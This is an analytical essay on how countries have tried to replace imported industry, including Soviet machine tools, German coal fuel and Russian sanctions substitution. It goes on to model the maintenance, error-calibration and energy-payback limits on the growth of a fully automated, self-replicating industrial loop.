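The Soviet Union tried to end its dependence on foreign industry by first buying complete factories abroad and bringing in foreign experts, especially Americans, under its first five-year plan (1928–1932), as American Heritage's *How America Helped Build Soviet Machine* describes. Gateway to Russia's *What role did Germany play in industrializing the USSR in the 1930s?* cites a historian's count of 170 technical-assistance agreements between 1923 and 1933, 73 of them with German firms. The foreign firm often designed the factory, chose its equipment and handed over the patents and know-how.

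Rozengol'ts, the Soviet commissar for foreign trade, counted 227,000 lathes in the country's machine shops (1934, in *Russia's Economic Growth*). Of the 159,000 installed since the Revolution, about 100,000 were imported, 70,000 of them during the first five-year plan. *Russia's Economic Growth* also reports that the domestically made share rose from 22% before the First World War to 30% in the 1920s and 38% during the plan. These percentages imply that Soviet factories supplied about 13,000 lathes between the Revolution and the plan and about 43,000 during it, so domestic production grew alongside imports. The domestic machines were mostly simple types, and the big new plants used foreign production equipment.

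Later the Soviet Union relied more on copying. *Reassessing Cold War Europe* describes how engineers reverse-engineered a single foreign machine to produce their own design. From the end of the first five-year plan until Stalin's death in 1953, copying and espionage were the main ways of acquiring foreign technology, apart from American aid during the Second World War.

In the terms used for replicating factories, the Soviet Union imported a very large seed. It already had railways, steelworks and a huge workforce, but it bought its first modern machine tools abroad instead of trying to make them with its old ones. It paid for these imports partly with grain exports, which continued during the famine of 1932–33.

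### Fuel and rubber from coal

Germany had plenty of coal and very little oil. In 1913 the chemist Friedrich Bergius patented a way to make liquid fuel by forcing hydrogen into coal. The historian Krammer reports that the process needs 200 to 700 atmospheres of pressure, a temperature of 400 to 600°C, and catalysts such as tungsten sulphide and nickel sulphide. The chemical company BASF had experience with high-pressure plants from making ammonia and methanol, but the first tank car of petrol made from coal did not leave its Leuna works until 1927, according to BASF's *1927 / Kohlehydrierung*.

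This petrol wasn't good enough for the best aircraft engines, so replacing the import created a need for several more plants to improve the fuel. After the Second World War, a German fuel executive told BIOS, a British body that investigated German industry, that the petrol's octane number was 78–79. (A higher number means that an engine can compress the fuel more before it ignites too early.) Adding iso-octane or a similar product raised the number to 102–104, but iso-octane reportedly cost 80 to 90 pfennigs a kilogram to make. Four other plants used a catalyst to change the petrol's chemical make-up, and *Synthesis of Aromatics* puts their combined intake at about 20,000 barrels a day by the end of the war.

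Germany also made a synthetic rubber called Buna from coal and lime. By the middle of the war, Buna met most of the country's demand for rubber. Heavy tyres still worked better with some natural rubber mixed in, which ships brought from Asia through the Allied blockade. Germany also imported oil from Romania, tungsten from Portugal and Spain, and ball bearings from Sweden. In 1944, Allied bombing wrecked much of Germany's synthetic fuel production.

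South Africa adopted a different German process, which turns coal into gas and then converts the gas into liquid fuel over a catalyst. The state company Sasol began production in the 1950s, well before other countries imposed an oil embargo over apartheid. Making fuel this way was then considerably less economical than importing crude oil, according to *Very much a work in progress*. The American contractor Fluor managed the construction of two much larger plants around 1980, so the country still relied on foreign engineering to replace foreign oil.

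At its peak, the synthetic fuel industry supplied over a third of South Africa's oil, according to Daily Investor's *Vital South African industry disappearing in front of everyone's eyes*. The government secretly bought much of the rest. The full cost of the synthetic fuel is unknown because officials kept it confidential, but Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching the World South Africa's synfuel issue* quotes an estimate that refiners received 3.5 billion rand, or $960 million, in compensation between 1985 and 1994. Sasol made large profits when oil was expensive and needed more subsidy when oil was cheap, as IISD's *Understanding the Role of Subsidies in South Africa's Coal-Based Liquid Fuel Sector* (2020) explains. Once sanctions ended, the industry could not compete with imports, and only one plant still operates.

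### North Korea

North Korea has made self-sufficiency its official ideology, called Juche. The policy's best-known product is vinalon, a stiff textile fibre made from coal and limestone using a lot of electricity. The main vinalon complex stopped production in the 1990s and reopened in 2010. Even this symbol of independence has depended on imports. Daily NK's *S. Hamgyong Province vinalon factory manufactures products using imported Chinese materials* reports that the factory restarted work with large shipments from China.

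North Korea's industry was much less closed than it seemed, because it relied on cheap Soviet supplies. When these ended in the early 1990s, fertilizer production, electricity and transport all declined sharply, and a famine followed. The country has no significant oil production and depends on China for most of its fuel.

North Korea has had more success with machine tools, which it has treated as a priority since the 1950s. It introduced its first home-made CNC machine (one that cuts metal under computer control) in 1995, and probably learned to build it by taking apart Soviet ones, according to Lincoln Daily News' *How a homemade tool helped North Korea's missile program*. In a 2017 Reuters story in the Antigua Observer, a defector estimated that the country had about 15,000 CNC machines. Defense News' *Long-sought manufacturing gains are boosting North Korea arms buildup* (2025) reports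 that older machinery had limited the quality and quantity of weapons the country could make.

Some of these 15,000 machines are foreign. The Reuters story describes a photograph of Kim Jong Un visiting a factory that used machines with the logo of the Swiss company ABB, and United Nations monitors named a Chinese supplier of the machines described as "homemade". *New Information on Shenyang Machine Tool Company's Illicit Sales to North Korea* (Albright and Faragasso, 2025) describes sales, in breach of sanctions, of advanced Chinese CNC machines that ran on Western software. An older, undated estimate in NTI's *Kusong Machine Tool Factory* puts North Korea's machine tools at the level South Korea reached in the mid-1980s.

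### Russia since 2022

Western countries stopped selling aircraft, car parts, advanced machine tools and chips to Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia had a large industrial base, oil revenue and a strong motive to replace these goods. It could still buy from China.

Russian factories made about 450,000 cars in 2022, two-thirds fewer than the year before. The biggest carmaker, AvtoVAZ, sold some Ladas without airbags or anti-lock brakes, and the revived Moskvich brand sold a rebadged Chinese model. Imports have since become more important. Re: Russia's *The Military Economy Has Contracted Dutch Disease* (2026) reports that Chinese sales of transport equipment to Russia rose by 41% in the first quarter of 2026, to $3.69 billion. High oil prices had strengthened the rouble and made foreign goods cheaper, which led to what it calls "reverse import substitution".

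Russian airlines have kept their Airbus and Boeing jets flying with smuggled parts. In summer 2026, 130 of the 673 aircraft at 11 airlines (19%) were grounded, according to The Bangladesh Monitor's *Russian airlines operating with 19% of fleets grounded*. About 10% is normal. By October, Russia had asked Vietnam to lease it aircraft with crews and maintenance, according to Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026).

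Replacing the foreign parts in Russia's own airliners has taken years. The MC-21, a medium-range jet, was close to production when sanctions forced its makers to replace the engines, the wing material and many other systems. According to RFE/RL, the new version is 6 tonnes heavier, and its range has fallen by a quarter, from 5,100 to 3,830 km. In February 2026 its makers still expected to finish certification that year. Ilyukhin (2026) reported in *В Росавиации рассказали о сертификационных испытаниях Superjet и МС-21* that the aircraft had passed only 38% of its certification tests by October. Prime's *Сертификация самолетов МС-21 и SJ-100 запланирована на 2027 год* (2026) gives 2027 as the new certification date.

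The smaller Superjet is further along, with 79% of its tests complete. But fitting Russian engines to the Superjets already in service is expensive, and Aeroflot's chief executive says the fleet will shrink without a subsidy (Meduza, *Aeroflot fears Superjet fleet will shrink without state help replacing engines*, 2026). From 2027, the government plans to charge passengers 500 roubles per domestic flight and 1,000 per international flight to help pay for 258 Russian-built aircraft (Euronews, *Russia plans ticket fee to bankroll struggling aircraft industry*, 2026).

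Estimates of Russia's progress in making its own machine tools look contradictory. Aris (2026) reports in *Russia's machine and tool production growing fast on innovation forced by sanctions* that domestic makers now have 34% of the market, up from 12–15% five years ago. But UNITED24 Media's *Russia talks self-reliance but 98% of its machine tools bought in 2024* reports that only 1.7% of the 693,000 machine tools Russian companies bought in 2024 were domestic.

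The second figure counts machines, and most of the imports must have been small. Chinese suppliers provided 71% of them for $1.61 billion, or about $3,300 each, and an industrial CNC machine usually costs many times that. The 34% is probably a share of money spent, which would explain most of the difference between the two figures. Domestic output did rise, from 5,300 machines in 2020 to 11,360 in 2024, or about 21% a year.

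A Russian-made machine can also contain foreign parts. In March 2026 Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service put the Russian content of finished machine tools at 70%, but said that 80–95% of the control systems and sensors still came from abroad, according to 112.ua. The service represents one side in the war, but Aris, who is much more positive about the industry, agrees that high-end machines still rely on imported components.

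Russia can make chips only with 90-nanometre features, which leading manufacturers achieved more than twenty years ago. No Russian factory makes photolithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. *Russia fails to lower dependency on tech imports* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) reports that a plan to make a Russian processor with 65-nanometre features collapsed in 2025, and that over 90% of the country's microelectronics imports come from China. The government aims to reach 14 nanometres by 2030, with a budget for 2026 to 2028 of about $3.3 billion, less than a sixth of the cost of one of TSMC's chip plants in Arizona.

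Bank of Finland economist Heli Simola found in *Recent trends in Russia's import substitution of technology products* (2024) that Russian companies mostly replaced sanctioned goods with similar ones from other countries rather than with Russian ones. In *Revisiting Russian war-time import substitution* (2026), she found that heavy investment had brought only limited progress and that many industries had become more dependent on imports.

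### China's chipmaking equipment

China is a more encouraging case. The United States and its allies restrict sales of advanced chipmaking tools to China, but the country is the largest market for such equipment, and its chipmakers can still buy many foreign machines while they learn to use Chinese ones. The government requires new chip plants to buy at least half their equipment at home and aims for 70% in older chip processes by 2027, according to TrendForce (2026).

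Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* (2026) estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of China's semiconductor equipment rose from 8% in 2021 to 23.2% in 2025, and projects 39% by 2030. *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment* (van Gerven, 2026) reports a higher figure for 2025, 35%, from the Chinese industry association. The two figures presumably cover different things. In September 2026, Financial News' *China's Semiconductor Equipment Self-Reliance Exceeds 35%* (2026) still put the share only slightly above 35%. At the pace Yole Group projects, about three percentage points a year, the share would reach 100% around 2050.

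Individual tools differ widely from the average. Chinese firms supply more than 40% of the machines that etch silicon or deposit thin films on it. Lithography and the most precise measuring equipment still come mainly from abroad, according to Yole Group's *Mainland China Semiconductor Equipment Industry 2026* (2026). Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's main lithography company, had its own machines in mass production by March 2026, its staff told City News Service (*Chip Firms Signal 'Localized Supply Chain' at SEMICON China 2026*, 2026). This is progress, but if these machines are for older chips, it is a much smaller achievement than matching ASML's best.

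Export controls have helped Chinese toolmakers in one way. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the controls push Chinese chip plants to develop tools with domestic suppliers, who can then spend their new revenue on research. Before the controls, a chip plant had little reason to risk its output on an unproven machine.

### Which goods are easiest to replace?

Countries usually replace imports of bulk goods before imports of precision equipment. Petrol, rubber and fibre can each be made from a local raw material, and one successful plant design can supply a large part of the demand. Small impurities or variations in these products usually do little harm. An aircraft engine or a lithography machine, however, needs hundreds of specialized suppliers, and a fault in one part can make the whole machine useless.

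| Product | Time to a home-made version | Remaining shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| European-style cheese, Russia | About 2 years after the 2014 import ban | Little |
| Large gas turbine, Russia | About 3 years after the 2022 sanctions | Meets most of the German specification |
| MC-21 with Russian parts | At least 5 years after the 2022 sanctions | Heavier, with less range |
| Petrol from coal, Germany | 14 years from the first patent | Needed additives for the best aircraft engines |
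| CNC machine tools, North Korea | About 40 years after machine tools became a priority | Still imported better ones |
| Most advanced lithography machines, China | Not yet in production | Everything |

These times are not strictly comparable. Germany had to invent its process, while most of the others copied something that already existed. Work on the MC-21 began long before the sanctions, and Aris, the source for the cheese and turbine dates, doesn't say how much earlier work went into the turbine.

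There are exceptions to this order. In a sample of 22 electronic products, Simola found that Russia had successfully replaced some fairly complex radio equipment but not simple cables, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russian struggling with import substitution study finds*. Complexity therefore cannot be the only factor. The order also reflects which goods countries most want to replace. Radio equipment has obvious military uses, and a government may leave cables to importers.

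Economies cut off from foreign supplies also tend to keep producing, but at lower quality. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *russian Industry Imitates Import Substitution, Degrading Technologically* (2026) says that Russian firms have adapted mainly by accepting worse products and less efficient production. The source is hostile to Russia, but the MC-21's lost range and the Ladas without airbags are consistent with its claim. Imports can get worse too. *The Russian arms industry and sanctions* (Facon, 2026) reports that arms makers are paying more for foreign components that are sometimes inferior.

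Trade through third countries makes all these economies look more closed than they are. One sign of hidden trade is its price. Korhonen and Simola (2025), in *From sanctions to price surges*, found that sanctioned goods became more expensive for Russia, often drastically, even when they came from countries that had imposed no sanctions. Counting only finished products also hides imports. If Russian firms have 34% of the machine-tool market and their machines are 70% Russian by value, Russian work accounts for about

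0.34 × 0.70 ≈ 24%

of the market's value. Some of the factories that make the Russian parts use foreign machines and materials as well, so the true figure is lower. China's 35% needs the same caution, because a Chinese etching machine may contain foreign pumps or valves.

Old equipment also hides dependence. StateWatch's *From DMG Mori to Kalashnikov* (2025) reports that Ukrainian military intelligence identified 1,400 Western machine tools at 160 Russian weapons plants, and that about 80% of the tools had probably arrived before the 2022 invasion. A good machine tool can last for decades, so a country can keep producing for years after losing its supplier. The aircraft groundings show what happens when such equipment begins to wear out.

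### Would automated industry face the same problems?

A government under sanctions and the designer of a closed industrial loop have different aims. South Africa's coal-based fuel failed by market standards because imported petrol was cheaper. That would not matter to a loop with no outside supplier, as long as the rest of the loop could support the coal plant. Aris says that before the sanctions, nobody in Russia wanted to spend millions developing a machine tool when a better foreign one cost less. Full automation would remove that incentive to buy abroad. A fully automated loop would also have no population to feed and clothe, and might have no enemies bombing its refineries.

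The cases of Russia and North Korea do not prove that a full loop is impossible. Russia has more than 140 million people and still imports most of its chips, but it has never had to choose between making chips and going without. North Korea comes closer to having to make everything itself, but its population of about 26 million is well below the usual estimates of what a self-sufficient economy needs, and it is also poor and badly run.

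But these countries had advantages that an automated loop might lack. They started with tens of millions of workers who could improvise repairs, with mines, railways and power stations already running, and with foreign machines to learn from. An AI system might supply much of the knowledge that Soviet engineers paid American firms to teach them, but it would help less with building and testing new equipment. An automated industry could skip the safety tests for passenger aircraft, but it would still have to run a new turbine or lathe long enough to find its faults.

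An automated industrial loop is likely to depend on a good starting stock of machine tools as much as a country does. The Soviet Union, North Korea and Russia all relied on foreign machines even when their stated aim was to do without them. The builders of a loop on Earth could likewise buy the best equipment available before trying to make it independent. A loop that started with crude tools would have to repeat much of the slow improvement that these countries avoided by importing.

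A growing industry would find it harder to live off a stock of imported machines. Russia's weapons plants can get by for years on machines they bought before 2022 because they do not need to double their equipment every year. If a stock of machines doubled every year, the original machines would make up only a sixteenth of it after four years, even if none had worn out. A missing part that an ordinary country could put off replacing would stop a fast-growing loop almost at once.

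Lower quality would also harm a replicating industry more than an airline. A heavier airliner burns more fuel, but a replicating industry would have to use its worse lathes to make the next ones. The invented economy in the previous section produces 50% of its stock each year and loses 10% to wear, so it grows by 40%. If home-made replacements worked 20% more slowly and lasted half as long, production would fall to 40% and wear would rise to 20%, halving growth to 20% a year.

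## How much work does it take to keep the machines running?

An industrial loop that can build every machine it needs will still shrink if its machines break faster than it replaces them. Bearings wear, pipes corrode, filters clog and measuring instruments drift. Replacing worn-out machines uses part of the loop's output, and repairs take time that could have gone into growth.

Suppose that a stock of machines, working without interruption, could make its own equivalent in T years. Upkeep takes a share m of the machines' capacity, including the time they stand idle, and the machines last L years on average. The stock then grows at the rate

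g = (1 − m) / T − 1 / L.

If T is 1, L is 10 and m is 0.3, this gives

g = 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 a year,

so the stock doubles in about 14 months. With no wear or upkeep it would double in about eight.

Growth turns negative when T is greater than (1 − m) × L. In this example, any one of three changes would stop growth:

| Change | Growth stops at |
|---|---|
| Slower copying | T = 7 years |
| Shorter machine life | L = 17 months |
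| More upkeep | m = 90% |

Smaller changes can add up to the same result. If copying takes three years, machines last five years, and upkeep takes 40% of capacity, growth is zero.

Dercuano, an online collection of engineering notes, points out that durability matters less once machines last several times longer than they take to copy themselves. It suggests aiming for a machine that copies itself in 24 hours and lasts long enough to do so eight times. With no upkeep, such machines would multiply at seven-eighths of the maximum rate, and doubling their life would raise this only to fifteen-sixteenths. But this argument omits upkeep, which reduces growth three times as much as wear does in the example above.

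The formula also assumes that a tenth of the machines fail every year, whatever their age. If every machine lasted exactly ten years, the stock in the example would grow at almost 0.7 a year, because few machines in a fast-growing stock are old enough to fail. The break-even point would be the same.

### What upkeep costs

It is hard to estimate m from published statistics because accountants treat most upkeep as a running cost. Statistics Canada's *Non-residential capital and repair expenditures* (2026) counts major renovations as capital spending, but not the repairs that keep equipment working for its intended life. *Tax Policy and Maintenance Behavior* (Mejia, 2024) therefore calls maintenance a "hidden investment". Most models of economic growth leave it out (Schmitz, *Maintenance and Repair*, 1999).

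US manufacturers spent $50 billion on maintenance and repair in 2016, according to US census data. That figure covers only work they paid outsiders to do, including work on buildings, and leaves out their own mechanics and materials (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, *Potential Cost Savings as US Manufacturers Spend Billions on Machinery Maintenance*).

*Economics of Manufacturing Machinery Maintenance* (Thomas and Weiss, 2020) surveyed makers of machinery, vehicles, electronics and similar goods. NIST's *Manufacturing Machinery Maintenance* gives the survey's national estimates for 2016 as $57.3 billion for maintaining machinery, another $16.3 billion for faults and failures, and $119.1 billion in preventable losses. Those losses included $100.2 billion in lost sales and $18.1 billion from downtime. The total is a poor guide to what a closed loop would lose, because most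 of it is lost sales, and a sale that one firm loses may go to a competitor.

On average, 45.7% of the maintenance was reactive, which typically means workers attended to a machine only after it had failed or stopped. The quarter of plants that relied on it most had 3.3 times more downtime than the quarter that relied on it least. Better planning may explain some of this difference, but plants with unreliable machines also have more breakdowns to react to.

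Mines and power stations stop for upkeep too. Canada's mines, quarries and oil and gas fields ran at 75.9% of capacity in the second quarter of 2025, down one percentage point. *Canada's Industrial Capacity Utilization Falls in Q2* (Liu, 2025) attributes the fall to wildfires and scheduled maintenance in oil and gas. Nuclear reactors typically shut down every 18 to 24 months for refuelling, and operators bring in hundreds of extra workers to do much of the maintenance then. An automated loop would need enough repair robots for these peaks, or would have to stagger the shutdowns.

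The growth formula needs upkeep as a share of the machines' value. *Depreciation and Growth* (Graff, 2026) measured this in a survey of 1,408 Ugandan firms, including motorcycle operators, food processors and the mechanics who serve them. Repairs, replacements and income lost during breakdowns cost 37% of a machine's value each year in motorcycle transport and 55% in food processing, about twice engineers' estimates for comparable American sectors. The worked example uses a total of 40% (30% for upkeep and 10% for wear), which is close to the figure for Ugandan motorcycles and therefore rather pessimistic by American standards.

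An industry with the costs of Ugandan food processing could still grow at a rate of about 0.45 a year if it took one year to produce its own equivalent, but it would shrink if it took two.

Upkeep costs more in remote places. In the most sparsely populated parts of northern Uganda, annual upkeep exceeds 70% of a machine's value, almost twice the share in Kampala, the capital. Graff argues that because breakdowns are unpredictable but urgent, a village mechanic sits idle between jobs and has to charge more for each one than a city mechanic with a steadier flow of customers. A small seed factory would have a similar problem. An AI system could supply the knowledge for a rare repair anywhere, but the factory would still need tools and spare parts for every kind of machine, even if it seldom used them.

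### What people still fix in automated plants

The commenter on Carl Feynman's Autofac who had worked in automated machining described much more work than changing cutting tips. If the system measured a part that was still dirty, it made a wrong correction and ruined one or two parts. Metal shavings got under parts and tilted them. Software sometimes lost the measurements from a production run, so workers had to measure 100 parts again.

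Two of the robots developed something like "nerve damage" because their badly routed wires flexed too much. A routine maintenance schedule would probably not cover a design fault like this. Somebody had to find the cause before anyone could fix the fault properly.

Machine builders have eliminated some of the routine work. Production Machining's *Cell's Benefits Derive from Sum of Its Parts* describes machines whose sloping inner walls let coolant wash the shavings into a trough. Modern Machine Shop's *Smart Machine Tool* describes a robotic cell that can run unattended for eight-hour shifts because it sets a part aside if a tool breaks or wears down while cutting it. MIT's *Auto Machine Shop* (2024) lists devices that calibrate machines, detect broken tools with a laser and refill coolant.

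Mazak, the machine-tool maker, set out to run one cell for 720 hours, or 30 days, without an operator. Its machining manager warned that this was difficult because the cell had to have enough coolant and spare tools for the whole period, and the jaws that grip the parts occasionally needed changing. Much of the equipment that lets a cell run unattended only postpones human work. A sensor can stop a machine when a drill breaks, and the machine may have a spare drill ready, but someone still has to restock the drills.

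### Robots that inspect and repair

*The AI Industrial Explosion* series uses US data to estimate which jobs a self-copying economy would need. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* puts installation, maintenance and repair tasks at about 6% of all labour. These tasks are among the hardest to automate because breakdowns are not routine and repairers often have to reach into cramped spaces.

Inspection is the easier part of the job. Fixed sensors can take many of the readings, and a cheap drone or four-legged robot can carry instruments elsewhere. A capable AI system could then work out what is wrong.

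Repairing a machine usually requires something like hands. Some humanoid robots are on sale at list prices of $13,500 to $20,000, and the Chinese company Unitree shipped more than 5,000 in 2025. In demonstrations, humanoids have loaded dishwashers and folded laundry, sometimes with a person steering them remotely, but they have not shown that they can use power tools or do heavy work. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* argues that this is largely because their makers design them for homes. Strength is not the main obstacle, since industrial arms can already lift up to 2,300 kg.

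Robot dexterity is improving quickly. In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a set of manipulation tasks that he thought current robots couldn't do. Within a few months the company Physical Intelligence had demonstrated most of them, and Holson then published a harder set.

Work that a robot cannot see may take the longest to automate. A person can plug in a connector behind a flange by touch, but today's grippers have almost no sense of touch. The article's guess is that if industry had to automate everything today, even with AI that could do any remote job, it would fail on a few per cent of tasks.

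People could do those tasks at first, but even a few per cent would eventually limit a loop that keeps doubling. If automation cut the labour needed for construction to a tenth, the existing workforce could support ten times as much construction, which is only a little more than three doublings. After that, the loop would run short of human repairers, just as it could run short of vitamin parts.

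### Designing for fewer repairs

Spare machines are the simplest protection against breakdowns. In 1956 von Neumann published a mathematical treatment of how to build reliable systems from unreliable parts. In the simplest version, three devices do the same calculation and a fourth takes the majority answer. If each of the three is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

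3p² − 2p³.

An error rate of 1% therefore falls to 0.03%. The device that takes the vote can fail too, and von Neumann showed that repeated voting keeps errors under control only if this device fails less than one time in six.

Spare lathes also make a factory more reliable, and a larger factory needs proportionally fewer of them. Suppose a factory needs ten working lathes and each is out of order 5% of the time. With exactly ten, all ten are working at once only 60% of the time. With twelve, at least ten are working 98% of the time. A small factory that needs only one lathe has to buy a second to get similar protection, which is 100% more lathes instead of 20%.

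This calculation assumes that machines fail independently. A spare robot with the same badly routed wires would probably have developed the same fault. A loop that copies one design everywhere is especially vulnerable to such design mistakes, though a single correction to the design also fixes all future copies.

The loop also needs stocks of parts between its plants. If 400 plants each ran 99% of the time, all 400 would be running at once less than 2% of the time. Without stocks, one stoppage could soon halt the others. In Freitas and Zachary's lunar factory, the parts warehouse was partly a buffer against such interruptions.

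**Replacing modules.** A repairer can swap a failed unit for a working one and mend the failed one on a bench, as airlines and data centres already do. Swapping a unit is easier than repairing it in a cramped space, especially if the unit has guide pins and connectors that a robot can use. But the loop has to keep spare modules in stock, and each extra connector is another part that can fail.

Dercuano predicts that a society with self-replicating machines would often recycle a broken machine and make another instead of repairing it. Railways offer some evidence that owners do less maintenance when new equipment becomes relatively cheap. Mejia studied locomotives and freight cars at seven large US railway companies from 1999 to 2023. When maintenance became 1% more expensive relative to new equipment, the companies did about 2% less of it.

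Short-lived equipment can therefore be a sensible choice. Suppose the machines in the worked example are replaced with simpler ones that last four years instead of ten but need only 5% of capacity for upkeep instead of 30%. If the new machines take no longer to make, growth rises from 0.6 to 0.7 a year. But melting down a whole robot because of a worn bearing would destroy its chips, so it would be better to salvage those first.

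### Keeping copies accurate

A repaired machine may run well and still make parts of slightly the wrong size. This matters more when the parts are for other machine tools, because the new tools may pass the error on. Suppose a tool has an error e, copying adds a further error u, and calibration removes a fraction c of the inherited error. The new tool's error is

e′ = (1 − c) × e + u.

Without calibration (c = 0), errors of 5 micrometres per generation in the same direction add up to half a millimetre after 100 generations. Random errors of that size would partly cancel, but would still typically reach about 50 micrometres. If calibration removes 80% of the inherited error, the same-direction error levels off at u / c, or 6.25 micrometres.

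Calibration needs a reference that does not drift. If a factory checked each new gauge only against the previous one, errors would build up from gauge to gauge. It could instead compare every gauge with one carefully kept master, or measure length with a laser whose wavelength is tied to a property of atoms and so does not change with wear. Temperature also needs a reference, which the melting points of pure metals can provide, because a one-metre steel bar grows by about 12 micrometres for each degree Celsius of warming. The loop would have to make these instruments, but its hundredth generation of machine tools could then be as accurate as its first.

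### Wear or obsolescence?

Official depreciation rates are probably too high an estimate of 1 / L for a loop that keeps copying the same design. They measure lost economic value, which is not the same as wear. A ten-year-old computer may be nearly worthless because newer ones are much better, even if it still works perfectly. A loop that kept copying the same design would not lose value this way. Binder's model of a fully automated economy uses the official US rates, which are typically 10–20% a year for equipment and 2–4% for buildings and other structures.

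Those rates also take normal maintenance for granted. Machines survive as long as they do partly because mechanics look after them. Mejia adds this effect to the usual equation for next year's capital:

K′ = (1 − δ + h) × K + X,

where K is this year's capital, X is new investment, δ is the rate at which capital would decay without maintenance, and h is the benefit of maintaining it. Anyone who uses official machine lifetimes but ignores the cost of maintenance will overestimate growth. Binder's model avoids at least part of this mistake, because its input-output tables include purchased repairs, and it charges for the robots and computers that replace the mechanics.

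Another problem is that the official rates depend on an asset's age and not on how hard it works. That is reasonable for a roof, which weathers at the same speed however many shifts the factory runs, but less so for a lathe. Binder therefore estimated what would happen if all depreciation rose in proportion to output. At emergency utilization, the level that plants could sustain in a national emergency, the growth rate of roughly 0.8 a year would fall by only about 2.5 percentage points. If every plant ran all 168 hours of the week, it would fall by about 9 points. Binder expects a real robot economy to operate between these two levels, because its machines would still have to stop for cooling, tool changes and maintenance.

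## Can a growing machine economy supply its own power?

Mines, furnaces and repair robots all need energy, so a closed industrial loop has to copy its power system along with everything else. A product's embodied energy is the energy it takes to make it, from digging the ore to installing the finished product. A power system's energy payback time is how long it takes to produce as much energy as went into building it.

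Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and yields 10 MJ a day. It pays back in ten days. A field of 1,000 such panels produces enough energy on its first day to make 100 more, so 1,100 are at work on the second day. If a power system has output P and payback time T, and all its output goes into copying it, then

dP/dt = P / T.

The growth rate is 1/T, which is 0.1 a day in this example, and the doubling time is 0.69 × 10, or about seven days. A loop that makes all its own power cannot grow faster than this for long, even if labour, factories and materials cost nothing. It normally grows more slowly because the rest of the loop also needs power. If a share s of the output goes into new power equipment, the growth rate is s/T.

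### Growing on borrowed energy

The solar industry exceeded this limit for years by using energy from coal and other fuels. The capacity of the world's solar panels grew by 45% a year between 1975 and 2015 (Louwen, van Sark and colleagues, 2016, *Re-assessment of net energy production and greenhouse gas emissions avoidance*). In 1992, a solar power system took about five years to generate the energy used to make it. Making enough of these systems to grow by 45% a year takes nearly twice the energy that the existing panels produce.

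Golden (2013), in *Global solar photovoltaic industry is likely now a net energy producer*, reports a Stanford estimate that around 2008 the solar industry was using 75% more energy than its panels produced. It probably began producing more than it used in 2012. By 2016, a panel could generate the energy used to make it in about a year, because that energy had fallen by 12–13% with every doubling of installed capacity, as Louwen and colleagues found. An automated industry could start the same way, with gas and coal plants powering the first solar factories.

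In 1977 the American company Solarex studied a "solar breeder", a solar factory that runs on its own panels, for NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. *Solar breeder* (Lindmayer, 1977) put the payback time at 6.4 years for a typical panel, or 3.8 in better conditions. *Energy Requirement for the Production of Silicon Solar Arrays* (Lindmayer, Wihl and colleagues, 1977) calculated when a breeder would start to benefit anyone else.

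Take a plant that makes all its own materials and equipment, and sells every panel. Its roof panels cost P years of their own output, where P is the payback time. Each year the plant makes panels equal to 1/P of its roof, so after t years the panels it has sold have produced t²/2P years' worth of the roof's output. They have repaid the cost of the roof when

t² / 2P = P,

which gives t = √2 × P, or about nine years for a payback time of 6.4.

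The Solarex team also simulated a plant that bought its materials and equipment and kept some of its panels to expand. With the better technology the team expected soon, a plant that kept 30% of its output stayed in energy debt throughout the simulation, because the panels it sold never produced as much energy as had gone into the materials it bought.

Solarex built a factory in Frederick, Maryland, in 1981. People called it a solar breeder because it used solar power to make solar panels, according to *BP Solar Photovoltaic Manufacturing Plant Closes* (2010). Its rooftop panels had a peak output of 200 kW, according to Energy Central's *Solar Re-onshoring*. If a panel took 6.4 years to generate the energy used to make it, the rooftop panels could have supplied the energy for only about 31 kW of new panels a year, very little for a factory that later had 500 workers. A manager there told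 Site Selection's *Maryland Spotlight* that intermittent power would make it difficult to produce wafers, and praised Maryland's consistent supply. BP, which later owned the factory, closed it in 2010 because production was cheaper overseas, and demolition began in 2013, according to Associated Press' *Wrecking Ball Swings At Frederick Solar Plant* (2013).

### What do payback times count?

Published energy payback times for the same technology can differ several-fold. For large American solar farms, *An Updated Life Cycle Assessment of Utility-Scale Solar Photovoltaic Systems* (Smith, Sekar and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.5 years in Phoenix, 1.2 in Seattle and 0.6 for a typical case in Kansas. These figures include manufacture, installation, maintenance and disposal, but not storage. The calculation counts each unit of solar electricity as the larger amount of fuel energy the local grid would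 have used to supply it.

That credit makes sense for a country replacing coal, but a loop that already runs on solar power has no fuel to save. The Kansas system uses 0.07 MJ of energy for every megajoule of electricity it delivers over 30 years. Without the credit, it would take about 0.07 × 30 = 2.1 years to deliver as much energy as it uses. The right figure for an all-electric loop is probably between the credited figure and 2.1 years, because the loop would not waste heat in fuel-burning power stations when it made its panels.

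Batteries lengthen a solar system's energy payback time. *Life cycle greenhouse gas emissions and energy footprints* (2022) gives an average of 3.8 years for a large system with batteries. Making the batteries accounts for 28% of the energy invested, so the figure would still be about 2.7 years without them. Differences in equipment, location and method must explain the rest of the gap from the Kansas figure.

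For other power sources, analysts more often publish the energy return on investment, which World Nuclear Association's *Energy Return on Investment* defines as the energy a process delivers divided by the energy used, directly and indirectly, to run it. The consultancy Thunder Said Energy calls it a "horrible metric" because almost every study calculates it differently, but has estimated it for many sources over 30 years of operation. Dividing 30 years by the return gives a rough energy payback time.

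| Power source | Return over 30 years | Rough payback time |
|---|---|---|
| Solar and wind | 10–20 | 1.5–3 years |
| Hydro, nuclear, gas and coal | Above 30 | Less than 1 year |

The conversion assumes that all the energy is used at the start, but nuclear and fossil plants use part of it to supply fuel as they run. The returns for coal and gas must also exclude the heat in the fuel, since a power station always delivers less energy as electricity than its fuel releases as heat. Fossil power therefore looks quick to copy partly because it draws on energy stored long ago.

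Binder did a broader calculation in 2026 using US input-output tables for 2017. In his model, he replaced workers with robots and computers, ran the factories at emergency utilization, and removed buildings and equipment that only served workers. With the current mix of fuels, the economy could grow at a rate of up to 1.15 a year, doubling in about seven months. When he electrified everything and supplied the power from solar farms like today's, the power sector's payback time was about 1.6 years. That alone would limit growth to 0.64 a year, and the whole economy reached 0.48, doubling in about 17 months.

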